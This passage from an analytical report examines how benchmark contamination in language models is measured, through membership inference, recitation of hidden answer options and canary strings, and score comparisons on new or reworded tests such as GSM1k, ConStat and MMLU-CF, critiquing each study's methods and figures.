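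Most of the apparent success disappears when the two groups of texts are alike. The same classifier did no better than chance on the training and validation parts of The Pile, which come from the same sources. Fu and colleagues ran membership inference on similarly matched groups, with up to 1,000 texts in each. The average AUC on pre-training data was between 0.49 and 0.53 for Olmo 2 and for Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a huge corpus for only one or two passes learns general patterns rather than individual texts.

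They then took the training texts from one source and the unseen texts from another. The AUC was high when the training texts came from the more predictable source and low when the unseen texts did, so the method was measuring how predictable each kind of writing was. An auditor who compared MMLU with newer exam questions, assuming the new ones were clean, could make the same mistake.

The most careful comparison so far uses Olmo 2, whose training data are public. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched training texts with unseen texts on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and quality. They also discarded any unseen text that shared 20 percent or more of its 13-word runs with the training data. Averaged over four model sizes, Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.66. Guided completion and the word quiz, the methods that can be run on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude,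 both scored 0.49. Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, report AUCs of about 0.5 for every method they tried that uses only a model's text output.

Removing the matching changed the AUC by as much as 0.42, in an unpredictable direction. On a collection of mathematical web pages, it raised one method's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct the results of a poorly matched study.

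GSM8K's training questions, which Olmo 2 saw about six times each, are an important exception. The better methods averaged an AUC of 0.88 on them, and about 0.97 for the largest model. The average was only 0.57 on ordinary web pages about mathematics, so the subject does not explain the result. Repetition alone does not explain it either, because general web pages with nine copies each were much harder to detect. Shi and colleagues link the effect to purpose-built maths datasets but do not establish what causes it. The better methods all need token probabilities, so an outsider could use them on Llama 3 but not on Claude.

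Even heavy repetition does not guarantee detection. The inventors of the order test had released a model trained on a random half of a file from PiQA, with up to 50 copies of each item. Random selection makes the two halves comparable. *Excess Separability* examined this model's internal activity for signs that it had been trained on the items. One of four comparisons looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but it came from the version with seven copies, not 50, and the p-value rose to 0.07 after a correction for uncertainty in the baseline.

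### Pooling weak signals over a whole benchmark

Dataset inference relies on the fact that a signal too weak to classify one question may still be detectable over thousands. It combines several membership scores for each question, then tests whether they indicate more strongly that a suspect set was in the training data than a set known to be unseen. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried it and two related methods on 25 models whose training data they knew well enough to check the results. Of 335 verdicts, 201 were correct.

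Zarzecki and colleagues tested dataset inference on three Olmo 2 models. For GSM8K, it correctly indicated that all three had trained on the training questions and not on the test questions. But it gave the same result for MMLU and DROP, and Olmo 2 had not trained on either benchmark. The researchers suggest that the method can produce these false positives when a benchmark's training and test questions differ in difficulty or style.

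They also compared newer models from several companies, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, Google's family of small open-weight models, which is separate from Gemini. On GSM8K's training questions, dataset inference flagged every family except Gemma 3. Gemma 3 also scored consistently lower on a second method, which checks whether a model becomes less confident when shown other questions from the same dataset. They infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on GSM8K's training questions. This is better evidence of a difference between families than the word quiz, because the method had given the right answer on GSM8K for Olmo 2. However, developers may legitimately train on these questions, and the result does not show what was in Gemini's training data.

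Membership inference also doesn't show whether a model can use what it was exposed to. Tests that hide an answer option come closer to showing this, as do methods such as ConStat that compare scores on original and reworded questions.

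## Which models can recite test material?

A right answer is weak evidence that a model trained on a question, because a model that knows the subject would get it right anyway. Reproducing the exact wording of a wrong option is better evidence. In the invented question about the bag of crisps, knowing physics is enough to work out option A, that the air outside presses on the bag less, but not to predict option C, "The bag loses weight", because the question's writer could just as well have written that the bag gets warmer or that the plastic softens. A model that supplies option C word for word has probably trained on the question.

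The strength of such evidence is a ratio of two probabilities:

strength = P(output, if the model trained on the item) ÷ P(output, if it did not)

Suppose models answer a question correctly 95 percent of the time if they trained on it and 85 percent if they did not. A correct answer then has a strength of about 1.1, which hardly changes the odds that a model trained on the question. Suppose they also recite a particular wrong option 30 percent of the time if they trained on the question and 1 percent if they did not. Reciting that option then has a strength of 30. Failing to recite it has a strength of 70 ÷ 99, or about 0.7, so it is poor evidence that the question was absent from the training data.

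These figures are invented. The 1 percent matters most, because if a model can often guess wording it has never seen, recitation is much weaker evidence that it saw the test in training. The guided-completion test in the previous section addressed this by comparing requests with and without the dataset's name. Most of the studies below make no such comparison, so the strength of their evidence depends heavily on how easy the hidden text was to guess.

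### Hiding one wrong option

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced the missing-option test in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*. They show the model a question with its correct answer and all but one of its wrong options, and ask it to fill in the missing option from its "benchmark knowledge". The model scores an exact match only if it reproduces that option's original wording.

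Some answer options can be inferred from the others. For example, every question in MMLU's Moral Scenarios subject has the same four options, so anyone who sees three can supply the fourth. Deng and colleagues therefore dropped questions with yes/no options, true/false options or mathematical symbols. They also dropped any question in which two options had a ROUGE-L similarity above 0.65.

The table shows how often each model reproduced the hidden option exactly. ChatGPT here is GPT-3.5 Turbo. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and OpenbookQA covers elementary science.

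| Test | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 52% | 0% | 1% |
| WinoGrande | 12% | 9% | 1% | 3% |
| TruthfulQA | 10% | 12% | 2% | 15% |
| HellaSwag | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenbookQA | 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| PiQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On MMLU questions, GPT-4 did only 5 points better than ChatGPT, although it is a much stronger model. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the test does not depend heavily on reasoning ability. That is reasonable, but the small gap does not rule out guessing, since both models may know enough to guess the easier options.

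The problem appears in one of the paper's own examples, which asks which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China. ChatGPT filled the blank with "Drug traffickers", as in the original. Because the question asks for the exception, its wrong options are real nonstate threats, and drug traffickers are among the first that come to mind. The options also give clues to the rest of the item. Models that see only the options score higher than they would by always picking the most common answer, and can sometimes work out the question.

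To check the method, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on MMLU's test questions, after which it filled in nearly 100 percent of the blanks. This shows that a heavily contaminated model scores high, but testing whether a clean model scores low would require similar questions that ChatGPT had not been trained on.

Llama 2 and Mistral are poor substitutes for such a control. Both are small, and Deng and colleagues observed that most of the open models they tried gave the correct answer regardless of the instructions. Meta had found near-complete matches for 10.9 percent of MMLU in Llama 2's training data, but the 13-billion-parameter model recited none of it. The model either had not memorised those questions or did not understand the task, so its score of zero does not rule out contamination.

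The GPT-4 result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's search, which found about 0.6 percent of MMLU in the pre-training text. GPT-4 could not have learned the wording of 57 percent of the hidden options from text containing so little of the test. OpenAI did not search the post-training data, which may have contained the questions. The search may also have missed copies, or GPT-4 may have guessed many of the options. No published evidence shows which of these explanations is correct, and more than one could be true.

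Anthropic's models took only a different version of the test, which hides a key word in a TruthfulQA question. Claude 2, which is a generation older than Claude 3, supplied the word in 23 percent of cases, GPT-4 in 17 percent and Llama 2 13B in 2 percent. When the prompt included the web address of the question's source, Claude 2's rate rose to 37 percent and GPT-4's to 29 percent. A web address often contains words from the page's title, so this hint may have revealed some answers.

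### Six models and 513 MMLU questions

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* applied the same idea to newer models in March 2026. It used nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. One task hides a wrong option, and the other hides the longest content word in the question. The audit covers OpenAI and Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but not Claude or Gemini.

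| Model | Wrong option, exact | Wrong option, at least half the words | Hidden question word, exact | Flagged by either task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 37.6% | 62.1% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.0% | 37.6% | 50.0% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 37.0% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 21.4% | 42.7% | 57.8% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9% | 43.5% | 60.0% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 76.6% |

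The first column is the best evidence of memorisation. It amounts to 80 questions for GPT-4o, 67 for Llama 3.3 and 110 for Qwen3. Chance could easily produce the 13-question gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but not the 43-question gap between Qwen3 and Llama 3.3. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are therefore about level on this measure, and Qwen3 is somewhat higher.

The audit does not establish how much of each figure comes from guessing. It describes no filter for answer options that can be guessed from the others, and it has no unseen questions for comparison. Even so, GPT-4o's 15.6 percent is far below the 57 percent that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-4. The model, the prompt and the selection of questions all differ, so the drop does not show that OpenAI cleaned its data. But it does make 57 percent risky to quote as a general figure for OpenAI's models.

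### Why 72.5 percent is not a contamination rate

The audit reports signs of memorisation in 72.5 percent of questions, averaged over the six models. It counts a question if the model reproduced at least half the words of the wrong option or the exact hidden word in the question, but both conditions are too easy to meet.

In the crisps question, the longest content word is "mountain". Many readers could fill the blank in "as a bus carries it up a ___ road" without having seen the question. The audit compares its results with a chance rate of about 0.002 percent, the rate for picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary. Language models learn by predicting words from their context, so the proper comparison is how often they correctly fill such blanks in new questions. That rate could well be tens of percent.

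The half-match rule is also loose. Option D in the crisps question is "The air inside turns to steam". A model that guessed "The air inside freezes" would match three of the six words, which is enough to be flagged.

If the two tasks detected memory of the same questions, they should often flag the same ones. They hardly do. The rates in the table imply that both tasks flagged 26.8 percent of the questions for GPT-4o:

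37.6 + 62.1 − 72.9 = 26.8

Two unrelated tasks with the same rates would both flag 23.3 percent of questions by chance (0.376 × 0.621). For Llama 3.3, both tasks flag 21.7 percent, compared with 20.1 percent expected by chance. The small excess may reflect some memorisation, or it may mean that questions with predictable wording also have predictable options. Most of the 72.5 percent probably comes from guessing.

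DeepSeek-R1's results look like a fault in the audit. The model never reproduced an option or a hidden word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of half-matches. The paper calls this "distributed memorization" and suggests R1 remembers what the options were about but not their wording. However, R1 writes long reasoning before it answers. If the scoring program compared the whole reply with the hidden text, an exact match would be impossible, but a long reply would easily contain half the words of a short option.

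The audit also measured R1's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions at 29.2 percent, barely above guessing, compared with 67.7 percent for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek built both from the same base model and reported about 91 percent for R1 on MMLU. A program that failed to find the answer in R1's replies would explain all these results without any special kind of memory. Excluding R1 raises the average for exact recall of a wrong option from 14.2 to 17.0 percent.

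### A web search and a formula for the gain

The audit's figure of 13.8 percent, or 71 of 513 questions, comes from web searches. For each question, a search tool returned five snippets. The audit counted the question as contaminated if more than 30 percent of its 8-grams appeared in the snippets along with the correct answer. The rates for single subjects are not reliable, because some are based on very few questions. The highest, 66.7 percent for philosophy, is six questions out of nine.

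In science and technology subjects, the web search flagged 18.1 percent of questions, while the models reproduced at least half of the hidden option in 55.9 percent of cases on average. The paper attributes the difference to memorisation that a web search cannot detect, but guessable wording would produce the same difference. The paper also notes that both methods rank science and technology subjects first, although the options in these subjects are often short terms or numbers in a pattern, which are easier to guess.

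The audit also reports that contamination raised MMLU scores by about 4 percentage points overall and 5.4 in science and technology. It cites the method of Singh and colleagues but did not compare scores on the whole test and the clean subset. Instead, it calculated

"gain" = accuracy × contaminated share × 0.4

The audit's gains are not evidence of score inflation, because the factor of 0.4 does not come from the models' answers and would give the same result if contamination had no effect. Some of the gains are also impossible. For the professional subjects, the audit gives an accuracy of 78 percent, a contaminated share of 12.7 percent and a gain of 4.0 points. The clean questions must then average 74 percent, and the contaminated ones would have to average about 105 percent to bring the total up to 78. In the social sciences, the contaminated questions would have to average about 103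 percent.

### The rewording experiment

The audit's remaining experiment tests whether models depend on MMLU's published wording. GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions from six subjects in two ways. The paraphrases used different words throughout, and the "indirect" versions described people, places or ideas instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 percent on the originals to 56.4 percent on the paraphrases and 54.5 percent on the indirect versions.

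Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o gained 0.6. The models may not have answered matching sets of questions, so the apparent difference between families may not be real. The scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the original questions correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 102, and all the other scores to whole numbers out of 96. The average drop is also uncertain, because the breakdown by subject gives 66.0 percent for the originals, which would make the drop 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

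A drop would not necessarily come from memorization. A model given a description of a historical figure has the extra step of working out who it is. The paper does not report any check that GPT-4o's rewrites kept the same answers and difficulty. Such a check matters most for Moral Scenarios, where a small change in wording can alter whether an act seems wrong.

The two largest drops, 19.8 points each, were in Professional Law and Moral Scenarios. The paper links them to contamination by citing high web-search rates in two other subjects, Professional Accounting and Philosophy. Neither Professional Law nor Moral Scenarios is among the 15 most contaminated subjects it lists, so at most two of the nine questions in each were flagged. The experiment therefore shows sensitivity to wording, which may or may not come from training on the test.

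### New questions as a comparison

A set of new questions can show how often models guess a hidden option without any memory of it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set, produced by FLAME, a system that generates multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, resulting in 1,854 questions on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance.

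Islam and colleagues gave the missing-option test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are recent models from three of the four families. All three correctly guessed hidden options much more often on older tests than on new ones, where they still got a small percentage right. The older tests were the machine-learning part of MMLU-Pro and two finance benchmarks, xFinBench and BizBench.

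That small percentage is useful because it must come from guessing. Islam and colleagues think that patterns in some lists of options made the next option predictable. Every new question also ends with "None of the above", which is easy to guess when it is the hidden option. Gemini had an extra advantage because it wrote the questions, which makes its low rate on them more convincing.

The gap between old and new questions is better evidence of memorisation than the audit's comparison with random words. But the two sets differ in more than age:

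- The test shows only the options that come before the hidden one. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options and FLAME's have five, so a model can see a longer pattern in MMLU-Pro.
- FLAME's wrong options come from particular mistakes in calculations with several steps. To guess one, a model might have to make the same mistake and reach the same number.
- Islam and colleagues kept only questions with options of five words or fewer, numbers or formulas, to make exact matching meaningful. Deng and colleagues had removed questions with mathematical symbols because such options can be easy to infer.

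A fairer comparison would use new questions whose options match the old ones in number, length and type. The existing result suggests that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all memorised some material from older tests. It does not extend to MMLU itself or to models from 2023 and 2024.

### What the BIG-bench canary string proves

BIG-bench's canary string is close to ideal for a recitation test because a model cannot guess its identifying part from context or work it out by reasoning. That part is a random code of 32 hexadecimal digits, with about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

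Models from all four families have produced the canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a LessWrong post, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as having done so. Llama 3.1 405B also gave the correct string when a user asked for it on a public testing site. The test is valid only if the model has no web access, so the same user's earlier attempt on Meta's own chat site doesn't count, because the system there looked the string up on the web.

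A model that produces the string without looking it up almost certainly trained on text containing it. But many documents besides the original benchmark contain it, because the makers of later benchmarks built it into their own canary strings and writers put it in blog posts about evaluation so that developers would filter those out too. Producing the string is therefore not enough to support the conclusion in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an earlier post on the same forum, that Google probably trained Gemini 3 on a broad set of benchmark data. *Gemini 3 Pro is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* draws the safer conclusion that Google did not filter out the string aggressively enough.

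Google apparently did not try to filter out documents containing the canary string. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Dave Orr confirmed that the company chooses other ways to remove benchmark material. Someone with direct knowledge of Gemini replied to the post that Google looks for text containing benchmark questions, whether or not the string is there. They considered this stronger than filtering by the string, but would do both.

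The disagreement is about what each filter misses. Searching for known questions can catch a copy that has lost its canary string, but only if Google has listed the benchmark. Filtering by the string can catch a benchmark that nobody at Google thought of, as well as a discussion that describes a question without quoting it. Using both would leave less test material in the data than either alone. Under Google's policy, though, even perfect filtering could leave the string in the corpus, so Gemini 3's knowledge of it is weak evidence that BIG-bench questions were present.

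Claude's case is harder to explain. According to the post, Claude Opus 4.5 can produce this canary string, even though Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that it filters out documents containing such strings. Anthropic may have missed some documents, or the string may have appeared in a form that its filter did not recognise.

A model's ability to recite the string is at best indirect evidence that it trained on BBH. BBH is a small part of BIG-bench, so a model that trained on BIG-bench files may not have trained on BBH's tasks. A model that cannot recite the string may still have trained on BBH, since copies of the tasks circulate without it. The evidence for GPT-4 is better because OpenAI itself reported the leak and excluded BIG-bench from its results. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) also cites this case.

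A better test would use BBH's own contents. If a model were given the first half of a list from the word-sorting task and produced the remaining words in their original order, it would be very unlikely to have guessed that sequence. The results would apply directly to BBH, and newly generated lists could serve as the control.

### Completing maths problems and code fixes

Such a control already exists for mathematics. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH, and asked for the rest. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8 percent. When the problems had been published after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model reproduced none exactly.

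Fluent guessing cannot explain this result, because it would have worked on the new problems too. Qwen also answered 53.6 percent of the shortened problems correctly, although the missing part often contained the question itself. Llama's low rate is consistent with Meta's own search of Llama 3's pre-training data, which flagged only about 1 percent of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math is a specialist model trained on large amounts of mathematical text, so its higher rate is probably due more to its training data than to any general difference in how the two model families memorise.

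OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 tasks from SWE-bench, over as many as 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the original human fix or specific details of the problem statement. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the test.

A fix that repeats the original's arbitrary choices, such as a comment or an unusual variable name, is good evidence that the model was trained on the repository. A match proves little when the fix is short and may be the only sensible one. The questioning also helped the models remember the answer, whereas a normal test gives them only the problem and the code. OpenAI's finding shows that all three developers' training data included some of this material, but the models may have recalled less of it when they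 took the test.

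## Do scores fall on new or reworded questions?

A model that recites a test question has memorised it, but this may not have raised its score. A more direct check is to give the model a second test that it cannot have seen and compare the two scores. If memory of the published questions raised the first score, the second should be lower.

The second test can use reworded questions or new ones. A reworded question keeps the content of the original, for example: "A closed packet of crisps puffs up while a coach climbs a mountain. Why?" A new question requires the same knowledge in a different setting, such as why a swimmer's ears hurt at the bottom of a deep pool. Rewording should barely change the difficulty, but a model that remembers the worksheet's answer about crisps and air pressure may still get the reworded question right. Remembering that answer is little help with the swimmer question,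 but that question may be harder or easier than the original.

The fall in a model's score therefore has three parts:

fall = score inflation + effect of any difference in difficulty + chance

If the new test is 5 points harder, even a model that never saw the original will score about 5 points lower on the new one. A lower score is evidence that the original score was inflated only if the investigator has shown that the two tests are equally hard or has corrected for the difference.

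### GSM1k, a matched test for GSM8K

The most careful test that matches new questions to old ones covers school mathematics, not any of the four main benchmarks. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that Scale AI commissioned to imitate GSM8K.

Annotators wrote 2,108 problems without any help from language models. Each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with about the same number of steps. Other annotators then solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded any problem whose two answers differed. After a further quality check, the team removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

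The team then used human tests to check how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, annotators picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K, or slightly easier. A check with two older models adds little evidence. One of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1 percent of either test, too few to reveal a difference in difficulty.

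The table shows results for the four families in percent. A negative fall means the model did better on the new problems. The main prompt contains five worked examples from GSM8K's training questions, and the last column comes from a second run with examples from elsewhere.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Fall | Fall, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
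| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 71.9 | 73.5 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5 | 77.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | −3.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B base | 81.7 | 80.6 | 1.1 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |

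Chance can move these differences by about 2 points for a model that scores 90 percent and by about 4 points for one that scores 50 percent. With the main prompt, only the two small Llama 3 models fell by more than that. The 70B versions barely fell, so the result is better evidence about small models than about Llama as a family. Small models from other developers also fell, by as much as 8 points for Yi-6B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI.

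Even the falls for the small Llama models are uncertain. With the second prompt they shrank to 2.3 and 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Examples from GSM8K may have helped these models recall GSM8K problems, or the main result may depend on the format of the prompt. Format affects scores in this study. With the second prompt, two previews of Gemini 1.5 Pro released a month apart scored 90.8 and 80.2 percent on the same GSM8K problems. The April version scored 3.5 points lower on the new problems, and the May version scored 1.4 points higher. The scoring program also marks some correct answers wrong if they do not follow the format of the examples.

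Meta's own overlap analysis estimated no gain on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B, though it would have missed any benefit from reworded problems.

### Why the best models barely fell

A model that can solve nearly all the problems has little to gain from memorising them. If a model has memorised the answers to a random share m of a test and gets a share a of unseen questions right, then

inflation ≈ m × (1 − a)

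GPT-4 solved 92.3 percent of the new problems in GSM1k. If it had memorised the answers to a quarter of GSM8K, its GSM8K score would have risen by only about 2 points, a difference that could easily go undetected in a comparison with GSM1k. Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 69 percent of the new problems, so memorising a fifth of the GSM8K answers would explain its whole 6.2-point fall. The GSM1k results therefore show that GPT-4's GSM8K score was barely inflated, but not that its training data was free of contamination.

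Zhang, Da and colleagues consider two explanations for why leading models' scores fell only slightly. Their developers may have been more careful with training data, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they trained on the old ones. They favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a fall, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

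GSM1k also cannot detect a general advantage from practising GSM8K-style questions. OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the questions in GSM8K's training set, and whatever GPT-4 learned about such problems would have helped it just as much on GSM1k.

The researchers also tested whether the models that fell most had memorised GSM8K. For each model, they averaged the log-probability of GSM8K's test text per character:

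familiarity = (1 ÷ number of characters) × sum of log p(token | preceding tokens)

Scores tended to fall more for models that assigned the text a higher probability, but the relationship was weak. The paper's abstract gives it as r² = 0.36, while the analysis calls 0.36 a rank correlation. A rank correlation fits the other statistics better, and would mean that the probability accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in the models' ranks.

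Some models do not fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest familiarity of any model and its instruction-tuned version had the highest, yet their scores fell by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Llemma, an open mathematics model, had high familiarity, but its score hardly fell, although its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. A developer can also inflate a score without training on the test, for instance by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

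GSM1k may not stay useful for newer models. The team withheld the problems but promised to publish them by June 2025, so a model from 2026 may have been trained on them.

### How ConStat corrects for difficulty

Matching a new test's difficulty to the original's by hand takes a lot of work. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead estimates the difference in difficulty between the two tests from other models' scores. It defines contamination as a score that is too high relative to those models' scores, whatever the cause, which is close to what this report calls "score inflation".

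1. Choose a model to examine and a set of reference models. The study used about 20 open models, including Llama, Mistral, Phi and Gemma models, plus an imaginary one that guesses at random.
2. Choose a second test to compare with the original.
3. Score every reference model on both tests. Sort the scores on each test separately and pair them by rank, the best with the best and so on, then fit a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve H converts a score on the second test into the score one would expect on the original.
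4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one: δ = actual score − H(score on the second test).
5. Repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and reference models, to see how easily chance could have produced the excess δ.

In the paper's example, a model scores 60 percent on the second test. Given that score, the curve predicts 37 percent on the original test, but the model scores 72 percent, an excess of 35 points.

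What an excess means depends on the second test. If the second test rewords the original questions, an excess suggests that the model depends on their exact wording, which the paper calls syntax-specific contamination. If it has new questions of the same kind, the excess is sample-specific, meaning that the model does better on the published questions than on others like them. If it is a different benchmark for the same skill, the excess is benchmark-specific. This last type is the weakest evidence, because two benchmarks can differ in many ways. When GSM8K was compared with MathQA, for example, models could work through GSM8K problems in writing but had to choose a MathQA answer immediately.

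Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models that they had fine-tuned on test questions. With new questions, it detected 98 percent of the models. Rewording was less reliable and could miss a badly inflated score. One Llama 2 model trained on reworded GSM8K problems scored about 50 points too high, but the comparison with reworded questions showed no excess.

### ConStat's results on ARC-Challenge and MMLU

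The table gives the estimated excess in percentage points. The MMLU figures cover only 15 of the 57 subjects, mostly in science and medicine. ConStat was not run on any GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

| Model | ARC, reworded | ARC, new questions | MMLU, reworded | MMLU, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B base | 3.4 | 6.6 | −0.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | −0.5 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
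| Llama 3 8B base | 0.0 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| Yi 34B base | 1.6 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| StableLM 2 12B base | 3.8 | 4.6 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Mistral 7B base (v0.1) | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.1 | −6.9 | 0.3 | −4.9 |

On new ARC questions, Llama 3 70B, Yi 34B and StableLM 2 12B each had an excess that would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. No model had an excess that significant on MMLU. Llama 3 70B's excess on MMLU was 3.4 points, with a p-value of 0.058, but Dekoninck and colleagues still think it "highly likely" that several of the model's benchmark scores are inflated.

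The chat version's result is a reason for doubt. Meta made Llama 3 70B Instruct by training the base model further, so it should have kept at least some of any memorised ARC answers, yet its excess is −1.4 points. The paper's tables include nine general-purpose base models with their chat versions, and in every pair the base model has the higher excess on new ARC questions.

The new questions themselves may be responsible. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn that a model is likely to find its own questions easier. Models trained on similar machine-written text might share that advantage. Developers often train chat models on such text, and Microsoft used a great deal of it for its Phi models. If so, base models would do relatively badly on the new questions, and ConStat would count this as inflation of their scores on the old ones.

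GSM1k, written entirely by people, gives some support to this explanation. Phi-2 fell by 6.3 points on GSM1k's problems, while ConStat found no excess when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new problems. But Mistral 7B shows the opposite pattern, with an excess of 8.3 points on GSM8K in ConStat and a fall of only 2.7 on GSM1k. Llama 3 70B's ARC excess of 6.6 points is still the highest of all the base models in the study, so part of it may be real.

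ConStat also measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If MMLU leaked into the training data of all of them and raised their scores by similar amounts, the inflated scores would count as normal on the curve.

### Confidence on original and reworded questions

A model might answer both versions of a question correctly but be surer of the version it trained on. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, test for this. A small Llama 2 model rewords each question, and the model under examination answers both versions. It is then asked whether each of its answers is correct, and the probability it gives to "yes" serves as its confidence. If d is the confidence on the original minus the confidence on the reworded version, the test statistic over n questions is

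t = average of d ÷ (standard deviation of d ÷ √n)

Pairing removes much of the variation between easy and hard questions. When the researchers fine-tuned two models on 1,000 questions from a newly released test, the method flagged those questions with p-values of 0.0002 or less. It did not flag other questions from the same test, which had p-values of 0.75 and 0.92.

They then examined ten open models, using 400 questions per benchmark and a significance threshold of 0.05. Four models were significantly more confident on the original ARC-Challenge questions, and four on the original MMLU questions. Only one model was in both groups. If rewording had no effect on confidence, about one model in 20 would cross the threshold by chance.

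Llama 3 8B Instruct was one of the ten models, but Zhang, Lin and Wan replaced the models' names with numerals, so readers can't tell which result is its own. They also reported p-values without the size of the differences, and a tiny difference in confidence may not change any answers. A clumsy rewording could lower confidence even without contamination. The check on unseen questions makes this less likely for that one test, but not for ARC or MMLU, whose questions are written differently. PaCoST needs output probabilities, so it can't test models that return only text.

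In a more recent experiment, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026, *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*) had one copy of a model pass on each question as faithfully as possible, and another copy answer from that version alone. They then replaced the faithful version with one to nine damaged versions, which had parts deleted, reworded or mixed with irrelevant text. With eight damaged versions, 10 of the 12 models scored higher than they had with the faithful one. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B did so in seven of nine settings. The paper attributes this to fragments that trigger the models' memory of the test.

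A simpler explanation is that eight damaged versions can together contain everything in the question, and seeing it worded several ways may help even a model that was not trained on it. The experiment lacks the obvious control of eight faithful versions. It also used only 100 questions from an unnamed benchmark and compared all nine settings with the same baseline score, so a baseline that was low by chance could make most of the settings look better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that either Llama model memorised a test.

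### MMLU-CF and the 15-point fall

On MMLU-CF, a replacement for MMLU from Microsoft, every leading model scores far lower than on the original. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites and narrowed them down to 20,000. They keep 10,000 private as the test set. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Fall |
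|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 73.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 70.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.7 | 64.8 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3 | 68.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0 | 68.9 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.4 | 57.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.3 | 71.6 | 13.7 |

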